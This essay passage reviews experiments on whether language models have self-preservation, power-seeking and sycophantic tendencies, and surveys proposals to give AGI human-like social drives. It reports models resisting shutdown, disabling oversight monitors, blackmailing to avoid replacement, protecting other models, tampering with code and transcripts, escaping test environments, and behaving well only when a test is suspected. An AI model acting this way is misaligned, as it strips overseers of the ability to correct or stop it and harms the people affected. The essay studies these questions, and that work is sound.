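To test for self-preservation, the researchers gave the model 400 simulated missions that would endanger its continued operation and recorded how often it refused partway through. They also found dilemmas to which a model always gave the same answer, made that answer threaten the model's survival, and counted how often it switched. To test for power-seeking, they used 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which gaining power had no obvious use for a task. They then had models write plans for a task under growing pressure, and scored plans higher if they proposed gathering resources or power early. To test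 for curiosity, they counted how often a model asked for more information when a user's question was ambiguous, and how often it chose to explore something unknown even when doing so was less safe.

Curiosity scores were generally low. Scores for self-preservation and power-seeking were in the middle and varied considerably between models. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored above 0.3 on self-preservation but not on power-seeking or curiosity. The scores depend on which questions the researchers chose, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that a model protects itself 30% of the time in general.

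These tests are weaker evidence of human-like drives than their names suggest. A model that asks what an ambiguous question means may be trying to give a useful answer rather than showing curiosity. A model that refuses a dangerous mission may be cautious about the mission rather than concerned for its own survival. Huang and colleagues define self-preservation as protecting one's own continuity in order to complete an objective, so a high score can't show whether a model seeks survival for its own sake or only to complete the objective.

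Two other tendencies, a preference for AI over people and sycophancy, scored higher, often around 0.5 or above. Sycophancy means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety, and the team measured it partly by challenging a model's correct answers and recording how soon it gave in. Sycophancy is the closest thing in the tests to a human social drive, and its source is fairly clear. Huang and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards models for answers people approve of. A model can therefore acquire something like a wish for approval without the brain circuits that may produce it in people.

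### A task to finish or an order to misread

Several models have resisted shutdown or replacement in tests since 2024. Researchers at two University of California campuses reported in 2026 that models had also protected other models from shutdown.

A survival drive is only one possible cause. A model may also resist shutdown as a means to its goal, since it can't finish a task once it is off. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The model tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of runs when its instructions included a strongly worded goal, and in less than 1% without the strong wording, Chin reports. Most of the behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the goal, whereas a survival drive would not.

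Huang and colleagues tested three Qwen models with and without a stage of written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the average score across the five tendencies by 18% to 33%, as one would expect if models work out that survival or power would be useful. But the increase was most noticeable in the preference for AI over people, and it is hard to see what goal that preference would serve.

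Threatening an agent that has no task is a cleaner test, and Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent experiment comes close to this. Their agents had no assigned task, yet GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, so reasoning from an assigned goal can't explain the attacks. But GPT-4o may have inferred that the goal was to survive, because the rules of its world were mostly about energy and death.

Ambiguous instructions are another possible cause. If a model is told to solve a series of problems and then learns that it will be shut down before it finishes, its instructions may not make clear whether finishing or allowing the shutdown matters more. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 prevented its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instructions about whether to allow it. When told to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in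 7 of 100 runs. Confusion about priorities could explain most of the 79 cases, but not these 7.

In October 2025 Palisade reported on a stricter instruction that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. Resistance generally fell, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Palisade's researchers suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may be the cause, because it rewards a correct final answer and so can teach a model to work around obstacles. A model trained this way would treat a shutdown much as it treats a missing file, working around it out of habit rather than from a wish to live or a considered plan.

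Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. This is harder to explain as an attempt to remove an obstacle to a task. Shutdown leaves the current task unfinished whether or not the model runs again later, so a model pursuing only that task should resist equally in both cases. A survival drive would explain the difference. But "you will never run again" is also the more dramatic line, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might respond to the drama.

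### Playing a part

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter, argues that tales of machines with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Gefter's first example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In his telling, GPT-4 couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a person online to solve it and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker became suspicious.

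Gefter calls this version wildly misleading. A researcher had suggested the hiring site to GPT-4 and used it on the model's behalf, since the model could not browse the web. Much of the apparent initiative came from people, but the excuse did come from GPT-4. The episode shows that a model could produce a convenient lie in a situation someone else had set up.

This criticism applies most strongly to experiments such as Emergence World, where the prompt supplied both the needs and the characters. It also applies to the best-known test of how models respond to replacement, published by Anthropic in June 2025. Many models from several companies resorted to blackmail in that test, but the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. A model might reasonably infer that blackmail was the expected next step in the story.

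If models are playing a part, telling them that the scene is fictional should change their behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami repeated their two-agent experiment with one extra sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o attacked in one trial out of six, down from five. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, according to the paper's table, though the paper's text describes the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials, as before.

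Masumori and Ikegami conclude that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a real survival instinct. They reason that people kill freely in games, so a model that was only playing should have attacked at least as often after being reminded that this was a game. The argument is fair but not strong. The original prompt, with its grid and energy points, already read like the rules of a game. The extra sentence may also have affected the model in a way unrelated to survival, such as by making it more inclined to play nicely. And with so few trials, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence made no difference.

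Anthropic's blackmail test provides better evidence against play-acting. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. A model that was only playing a role would have no reason to hold back once it recognised the test. But a model that suspects a test may behave well because it has learned what testers want. That would weaken the case for play-acting, but it would also make every low score less reassuring, since the model may have behaved well only because it noticed the test.

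### Stories about machines

A model can imitate stories about doomed computers without play-acting, because it can continue a scene the way such a story would without recognising the scene as fiction. If the behaviour comes from these stories, changing the text models are trained on should change how they behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether models learn behaviour from what people write about AI. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving badly or well. More text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, while more text about good behaviour lowered their score for harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Because the researchers varied the text themselves, this is good evidence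 that models do learn behaviour this way. The scores covered many kinds of harmful choices, though, so they don't show how much of any model's self-preservation comes from such text.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 1,000 examples for each of its three worst tendencies, including self-preservation. The share of staged cases in which it did something harmful without being caught fell from 32% to 25%. Anthropic had a similar result with a much larger model. In May 2026 it reported that training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI lowered its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or close to zero. This fits the imitation theory but doesn't prove it, because good examples can correct bad behaviour whatever caused it.

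Anthropic's researchers also found Claude models secretly tampering with code, helping a user commit fraud, altering transcripts, and encouraging a user to share private information. Chin concludes, more pessimistically, that fixing one behaviour leaves the same underlying motive to produce others. That is possible, but helping with fraud or encouraging a user to share private information doesn't suggest that a model is protecting itself. These behaviours could just as well have separate causes.

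Another Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern of activity in its network for each one. They then artificially strengthened some of these patterns while the model worked. Strengthening the desperation pattern made an early version of the model more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while strengthening the calm pattern made it less likely to do so.

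This experiment weakens the contrast between imitation and drive. Claude learned the concept of desperation mostly from human writing, yet the concept affects Claude's own behaviour in roughly the way desperation affects people. In that respect it works like a motive. Unlike hunger, though, it doesn't persist until a need is met. The patterns in Claude mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, and the researchers did not find that they tracked a mood over time, so the desperation can disappear if the next passage is about something cheerful.

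Imitation combined with effects of this kind fits the most results. Models may kill in one scene and sacrifice themselves in another because people write about both, and different companies' models may behave very differently because each company trains its assistants differently. This explains less about o3 and Grok 4, whose behaviour seems at least as likely to come from a habit of getting around obstacles.

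### Feelings and everyday use

None of these experiments can show whether a model feels anything. Masumori and Ikegami asked their agents how they felt at every step, and agents in Emergence World had to end each turn by naming their mood in two or three words. A model that felt nothing would also have answered. Neuroscientists infer that loneliness is unpleasant for mice partly because mice avoid places where their isolation neurons have been active. The same inference is much weaker for a language model, because a system trained on human writing would probably make human-like choices whether or not it had feelings. The emotion patterns in Claude don't resolve this, since a pattern can influence behaviour without being felt.

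The experiments also can't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because researchers design the scenes to provoke it. Apollo describes its work on o1 as a test of what the model can do, rather than what it is inclined to do. If a model misbehaves in 90% of runs of one scene, but real users create a similar situation only once in a million sessions, ten million sessions would produce about nine incidents. Another model might behave perfectly in 100 runs and still have a true rate of misbehaviour as high as 3% in that scene, which would mean many incidents if the situation were common.

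Anthropic had seen no blackmail of this kind in actual use when it published its test in 2025, but companies now give agents longer tasks and more access. A better estimate of how often it happens would have to come from the records of working agents, because people interrupt, cancel and replace agents mid-task every day.

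## Would human-like drives make a powerful machine more dangerous or safer?

People can usually stop an agent that misbehaves, but not always in time. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems, as Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI*. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel said the models were amoral rather than evil, and were just trying to complete their goals. If he is right, a machine without human drives can still do harm just by pursuing its task. Giving it compassion might restrain it, but might also bring anger, pride and envy.

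### Drives that people can live with

Suppose a man is furious with a colleague at five in the afternoon. By nine the next morning, after a night's sleep, he has mostly calmed down. A machine that thought 1,000 times as fast would have the equivalent of almost two years in that time. Its anger might also fade 1,000 times as fast, depending on how its builders had copied the emotion. If the anger lasted, the machine could spend the time planning, and if it also ran the company's payroll and email, it could act before anyone came back to work.

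Companies also run many copies of the same machine. If ten accountants each have a 10% chance of going along with a fraud, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is one in ten billion. Real accountants influence each other, but they differ in temperament, so somebody will probably object. Ten copies of a machine have the same temperament, so if there is a 10% chance that the machine's loyalty to the boss outweighs its honesty in a case like this, there may be a 10% chance that all ten go along.

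Fear of discovery keeps many people honest. Suppose someone gains 10 from a fraud but loses 100 if it is discovered. With a 20% risk of discovery, the fraud is worth 10 − 20 = −10 on average, so even someone who doesn't care about honesty will avoid it. A machine clever enough to cut the risk to 1% would gain 10 − 1 = 9 on average from the same fraud.

Some ways of satisfying a drive did not exist while the drive was evolving. People who want admiration, such as teenagers who want to be popular, have to earn it, buy it or fake it, because they can't directly alter other people's minds. A machine could start with the same desire. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has an imaginary pessimist describe a machine that brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so that they can feel more adulation than any human ever has.

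Mineault and colleagues point out that people also favour those who are close to them, whether by family, politics, gender or race. A machine with this tendency might feel closer to other machines. In Byrnes's theory of social drives, people find a friend's misery painful and an enemy's rewarding. A machine with these drives wouldn't care whether humans suffered if it saw them as neither friends nor enemies, and would enjoy their suffering if it saw them as enemies. Even if it first saw humans as friends, a few bitter conflicts over who controls the off switch might be enough to make it see them as enemies.

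Removing the bad traits may damage the good ones. A sense of fairness, for instance, may share its roots with envy. Here is a simplified version of a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

value = own share − 0.6 × difference between the two shares

Suppose an agent values an outcome at its own units minus 0.6 times the gap between it and its neighbour. If it has 10 units and its neighbour has 4, the value is 10 − 3.6 = 6.4. Giving away three units leaves both with 7 and raises the value to 7, so the agent shares. If the agent has 4 and the neighbour has 10, the value is 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, but destroying six of the neighbour's units leaves both with 4 and raises the value to 4. The same dislike of inequality makes the agent generous when it is ahead and destructive when it is behind. Fehr and Schmidt gave being ahead and being behind separate weights, so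 a programmer could set the weight for being behind to zero. Nobody knows whether the brain's circuits for the two can be separated as easily.

### Safer because we know what people are like

In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued that an AGI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition could be made safer than other kinds. They thought it appropriate, and even crucial, to reason about such a machine as if it were a person, which most writers on AI safety warn against. As Everitt, Lea and Hutter explain in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the group saw an advantage in how much people already know about human drives, because they could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training. People have no comparable experience with a machine that maximises an arbitrary score.

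Jilk's group also suggested that drives promoting social interaction may be essential to developing human-like abilities. A child learns to talk partly because it wants to be with people who talk. If a machine needed such drives to learn, its builders would have to include them anyway, and could try to base its good behaviour on them.

Everitt and colleagues describe an objection from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI. A machine that merely resembles a brain may lack the safeguards that an exact copy would have. Jilk's group replied that proving anything about any type of AGI will probably be hard. This reply is fair but limited. It means that the lack of a proof doesn't make a human-like design worse than its rivals. It doesn't show that our knowledge of people would apply to a machine with unusual powers, since even knowing someone well in ordinary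 life may not tell us how he would act with great power.

Herd has since given up this optimism. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, he writes that he still endorses much of the 2017 logic but not its conclusions, which he only half endorsed at the time as a compromise with his co-authors. He now doubts that builders will manage to copy people's social instincts, because these are so hard to work out. He also thinks that people behave well only within a particular kind of society, which a machine would not share. In his view, a few people without compassion were enough to start genocide and slavery, while others convinced themselves that the victims weren't really human or went along because they feared for their families.

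Herd still finds the comparison with people useful, but now mostly as a warning. People pursue goals, deceive each other and are sometimes dangerous in proportion to their abilities, so anyone who pictures AGI as a clever person without social instincts will be appropriately worried. He estimates that the mechanisms behind kind behaviour are weak or absent in 5% to 10% of people, so even a perfect copy of a randomly chosen person would be risky.

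His revision seems right. The 2017 argument holds only if builders copy the social drives correctly and the drives then work in a machine as they do in people. Neuroscientists understand the circuits behind these drives only in outline, and nobody has tested any such drive in a machine that could escape human control.

### Hinton's machine mothers

The best-known proposal for a caring machine comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI agent would soon develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He argued that builders should stop trying to dominate such machines and give them maternal instincts instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*).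 He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby controlling its mother.

Hinton has repeated the idea many times since. At a later conference in Toronto, he added that only caring machines could protect people from rogue ones and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* presents LeCun as an ally. The idea does fit LeCun's design, in which a fixed module could make the machine uncomfortable when people nearby seem unhappy.

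Critics have attacked the metaphor more than the mechanism. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* calls Hinton's theory strange. A columnist at TechCentral.ie thinks Hinton turned to biology because engineers have no satisfying answer to the problem of control. The columnist also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal instincts are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. That objection isn't decisive, since a program could simulate hormones.

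A more practical difficulty is that maternal care, even in mice, depends on several circuits that interact with hormones and experience, and scientists don't fully understand any of them. Hinton seems aware of this. TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* quotes him saying that evolution put "a huge amount of work" into letting the baby control the mother. He hasn't explained how engineers would do the same work, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that nobody has a reliable method.

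Even a perfect copy of maternal instinct might be unwelcome in a machine. A good mother responds to her baby's cries, but she also constantly overrules him, for example by stopping him from crawling into the road. A machine that treated every adult as a toddler might stop people from riding motorcycles, climbing mountains and perhaps voting. Mothers also care mainly about their own children, so the machine would have to treat all of humanity as its offspring.

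Hinton has a better argument that the instinct would last. He expects most of these machines not to want to remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die. Omohundro's book-loving agent protects its goal from the arsonist by the same reasoning. But the reasoning also applies to an instinct that builders have got slightly wrong, so a machine that smothers people would resist correction as firmly as a good one.

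### Programs that share their food

Researchers have built a crude form of concern for others into small simulated agents. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes agents that learn by reinforcement to keep their own energy near a set level and can pass food to a partner. Some agents could perceive how hungry the partner was ("cognitive empathy"), some had their own internal state affected by the partner's hunger ("affective empathy"), and some had both.

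Agents shared reliably only when their internal states were coupled to their partner's. Seeing that the partner was hungry did not by itself lead them to share. Agents with both kinds of empathy, seeing the partner's state and being coupled to it, shared more selectively.

Perceiving a partner's hunger isn't enough to make an agent share food. Suppose an agent is one unit short of food, its partner is five short, and the agent has one unit to eat or give away. If drive is the square of the deficit, eating lowers the agent's own drive from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. Giving the food away lowers the partner's drive from 25 to 16, a fall of 9. If the agent's reward counts only its own hunger, giving earns it nothing, however clearly it sees the partner starving. If its reward also counts half of the fall in the partner's drive, giving earns it 4.5, so it gives the food away.

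A sequel, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), was somewhat more realistic. In the earlier study, agents had direct access to each other's internal states, which people don't have. In the sequel's final experiment, an agent learned from its own internal changes how an internal state relates to what others can observe, then used this to infer its partner's state. This resembles the step in Byrnes's theory where the brain uses a predictor trained on its own feelings to read someone else's. The experiment shows that this step can work in a program, but not that the brain uses it.

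Empathy can also make competing agents less harmful. The program in *EMOTE* (2023) models another player by simulating itself in an equivalent situation. In adversarial games, every version of the empathic agent harmed the other player less often than a selfish agent. It also did less harm and won more often than an agent using an earlier method of sympathy, although the study's benchmark agents did even less harm.

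These results support the part of Hinton's proposal about motivation, that knowing someone's needs is not enough to make an agent help. But the agents lived in tiny worlds and could not cheat. A more capable agent whose comfort depended on a reading of its partner's hunger might find it easier to change the reading than to find food, just as an agent can tamper with its own energy gauge. The programmers also chose who was coupled to whom, so the agents never had to decide whom to care about.

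### What to copy and what to leave out

Few researchers who study the brain to make AI safer want to copy all of it. Mineault and colleagues say a naive copy might inherit human habits such as warfare, systematic bias and failure to cooperate across social boundaries. They suggest working out what the brain rewards, then discarding whatever leads to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. They also think a machine's values should perhaps differ from ours, because species that compete for the same niche often end up in conflict.

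They do expect some human rewards to help. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. A machine with social drives would want to avoid causing so much suffering. A cautious explorer would avoid drastic changes to the world even if it misunderstood its instructions. A homeostatic drive would make each extra paperclip less rewarding than the last.

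The obstacle is finding out what the brain rewards, which changes with age and circumstances. Many different reward functions could also produce the same behaviour. Mineault and colleagues describe a less ambitious approach by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, who start from the values that all mammals share. A machine could take these as its first guess about what people want and learn the details by watching them. It would then use human drives as information about people, without necessarily having the drives itself.

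Byrnes has gone furthest in deciding which drives to install. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assume that someone has already built a brain-like AGI, that it lies and cheats to get its reward, and that its programmers ask what reward function to use instead. He would give the machine the drives behind compassion and the wish for approval, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

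He would omit the hostile versions of both, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights. In his theory's formula, reward = F × A × P, this roughly means preventing F, which is negative for enemies, from falling below zero.

A machine driven by sympathy alone would be dangerous, because the surest way to make people feel good might be to strap them to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this, since a machine that took pride in respecting people's wishes would be ashamed to do it. The two drives must be balanced. Byrnes reasons that very strong sympathy would lead to the heroin drips and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so some range in between should work.

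Balancing a machine's sympathy against its pride isn't guaranteed to keep it safe. Let s be the strength of its sympathy. Suppose it values helping someone in trouble at 10s and avoiding the effort at 2, so it helps only if s is above 0.2. Suppose it also values forcing bliss on unwilling people at 100s and the pride it would lose by doing so at 50, so it refuses only if s is below 0.5. Any value between 0.2 and 0.5 gives a machine that helps people and otherwise leaves them alone. But if the machine could reach ten times as many people, it would value forcing bliss on them at 1,000s. If the loss of pride still counted for only 50, the machine would refuse only if s were below 0.05, which is too low for it to help anyone. A setting that worked in the laboratory could therefore fail as the machine grew more powerful, unless the loss of pride grew with the number of people it wronged.

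Byrnes also worries about whom the machine would care for. People feel sympathy in response to faces, voices and touch, and sometimes feel it for teddy bears. A machine might fail to care about people, or spend resources on the welfare of toys. He thinks programmers could use ordinary face and speech recognition software to direct its concern towards humans, and could also choose whose approval it wants.

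Pride raises a harder problem, because it may depend on the chance of being caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures somebody catching him, which suggests that a machine too clever to be caught would feel no restraint. But he also worries about lying to people who wouldn't mind, and he isn't much bothered by annoying someone when he disagrees and is confident that he's right. He concludes that his honesty rests on how he wants to see himself, and that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way.

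Rewarding a machine whenever a chosen person approves of it is probably the wrong way to make it honest. The machine would learn that seeming honest pleases people and is easier than being honest. Byrnes prefers to start from a desire that has nothing to do with approval. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other people who know about wine, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, a machine that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to admire clear, truthful people and take pride in being clear and truthful itself.

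This idea is ingenious, and Byrnes says it partly describes his own temperament. But it needs several mechanisms to work together, and he is still unsure how one of them operates. He expects the scenario he describes to end badly, and is looking for a plan that might work because he doesn't currently see one.

### A chosen aim or social instincts

Byrnes sees two broad approaches to building brain-like AGI, one of which is to copy human social drives. In the other, programmers choose an aim, such as designing a better solar cell without harmful side effects or doing whatever the user asks, and build the machine to pursue it. Programmers who rely on social drives can't state the machine's aims in this way, and have to trust the process that formed them because a similar process sometimes makes people kind.

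Each approach has something the other lacks. Good people exist, so we know that social drives can produce good motives in a highly intelligent mind. Nature offers no example of a powerful mind whose makers chose its aim. On the other hand, a clearly stated aim gives engineers something to check. Byrnes has recommended research on both, partly because builders could combine them, for instance by giving a machine with a narrow task some compassion in case the task goes wrong. He has since become much more pessimistic about chosen aims. He doesn't know how to take a complicated aim in ordinary language and make it the goal of a brain-like AGI. (He thinks that plain language works for LLMs only because they mostly imitate people.)

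A machine with social instincts would differ from people in body, upbringing and speed of thought, and would probably have an incomplete set of drives, so it would be harder to argue from human behaviour that it was safe. Its builders would need to understand how drives and experience combine to form a conscience, and Byrnes says that somebody still has to write the textbook on this.

Many people suggest raising the machine in a loving family. The developmental psychologist Gopnik proposes that researchers worried about AI's values look to parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. This seems worth trying, since these people have experience bringing up beings who will one day make their own decisions. Byrnes objects that upbringing alone cannot supply the drives it depends on. Some people who raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with great affection have lost limbs to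 them. A child responds to kindness because it has inherited ways of responding. Yudkowsky adds that a programmer who doesn't know how to make a machine nice won't know how to make one that becomes nice when treated well, since that is a more complicated design.

Jilk's group avoided this mistake by proposing a human family only for a machine that already had human social drives. Byrnes thinks that might well work but doubts that companies would have the patience. At 1,000 times human speed, a machine could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of conversation with people at their own pace, training would take at least seven months, and a rival who skipped the family would finish first. Byrnes suggests that the machine might learn most of what it needs from videos labelled to show which characters deserve admiration.

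The effects of a good childhood might also fade. A brain-like AGI would keep learning afterwards, and Byrnes expects it to settle into whatever habits suit its drives and surroundings, as grown children often do. He still thinks childhood can matter. Severe neglect in Romanian orphanages did lasting damage, and a machine might do something irreversible, or rewrite its own motives, while its early lessons still influenced it.

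### A machine with no drives of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, would rather not give a powerful machine any drives. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI, and he founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the machine would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. The machine would have no goals in the world and would not act in it.

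The Scientist AI would be trained to explain people rather than to imitate or please them. An LLM trained on many pleas for mercy learns to write similar ones, whereas the Scientist AI would treat a plea as an observation and try to infer what made the person write it. If this worked, it would model the fear of death in detail without acquiring anything that functions like that fear.

Bengio's group wants to use such a machine for research and as a guard for AI agents that do have goals. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software blocks it if the probability is above a limit. The limit has to be very low. If an agent takes a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The estimates also have to be accurate for situations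 that have never occurred, which is where people would need them most.

People could turn a drive-free machine into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out that action. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of this worry from Bostrom and the writer Gwern, who expect companies to find it hard to resist building agents because agents are more useful than tools. Events since 2018 have proved them right. A drive-free machine could still be valuable in a world full of agents, but it won't prevent anyone from building them.

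Others think that a machine without drives could not be generally intelligent. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, treats drives as the basis of agency. He argues that an agent without curiosity or a sense of self-preservation could not succeed in a dangerous and changing world, and that self-preservation leads to more specific drives, such as avoiding risk and seeking dominance. He also expects that any good "factory settings" will weaken as the agent learns, or that the agent will choose to drop them. He thinks people should expect no better behaviour from AGI than from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

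Part of this follows from how Minai defines general intelligence, as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf. An agent that does this needs to look after itself, but it doesn't follow that a machine needs such a drive to answer chemistry questions or predict the effects of an action. His standard is also worrying for the machines he has in mind. People put up with imperfect waiters and dogs because a single waiter or dog can do only limited damage, but the same lapse in thousands of copies of a powerful machine could be catastrophic.

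### Emulated people

Engineers who emulated a whole person would not have to decide which drives to copy, because the emulation would include all of them. According to Everitt and colleagues, Daniel Eth argued in 2017 that emulation is probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if the people emulated are unusually moral. A nurse who cared about her patients should still care about them after being emulated, without anyone having to write a formula for compassion.

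But she would wake up in circumstances no human has lived in. A company might own the computer she runs on, and could pause her for a year or make a hundred copies of her without asking. If she ran 1,000 times faster than her friends, a ten-second reply from one of them would take almost three hours for her. She might be able to edit her own brain and remove her feelings of guilt. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both doubt that an emulation would remain as moral as the person it came from, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. Mineault and colleagues similarly note that identical twins can lead very different lives despite having the same genes. They add that choosing even an exemplary person such as Gandhi to emulate would raise difficult questions about identity and values.

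Errors in an emulation might also take time to show. Antidepressants and lack of sleep can change how people learn and feel without changing most of the brain's wiring. Slightly wrong rules for plasticity could have similar effects. The emulated nurse might recognise her family and pass every test on her first day, but her personality might gradually change afterwards.

Cost would limit the danger at first. Running one human emulation at normal speed might take tens of thousands of today's most powerful chips, so the first emulated people would probably be few and slow. Their owners could watch how they coped before making more.

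Partial copies of the brain are a more immediate concern, because researchers will understand some aspects of the brain long before they can emulate all of it. If researchers first worked out how the cortex learns, AI companies could build the capable but indifferent machine that Byrnes fears. Researchers may also be tempted to fill gaps in an emulation with trained neural networks. The result might behave like the original person for half a minute, then diverge as its artificial parts learned in ways that no brain does. Critics of emulation research conclude that it would be harmful unless it succeeded completely. They may exaggerate the research's influence, since AI companies have made most of their recent progress without help from neuroscience and may well build AGI before anyone can emulate a person.

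The order of discovery would also matter. If researchers mapped the hypothalamus in detail before anyone understood the cortex, they would learn more about compassion than about intelligence. A company could do little with that knowledge except try to make its machines kinder or, if it chose badly, angrier.
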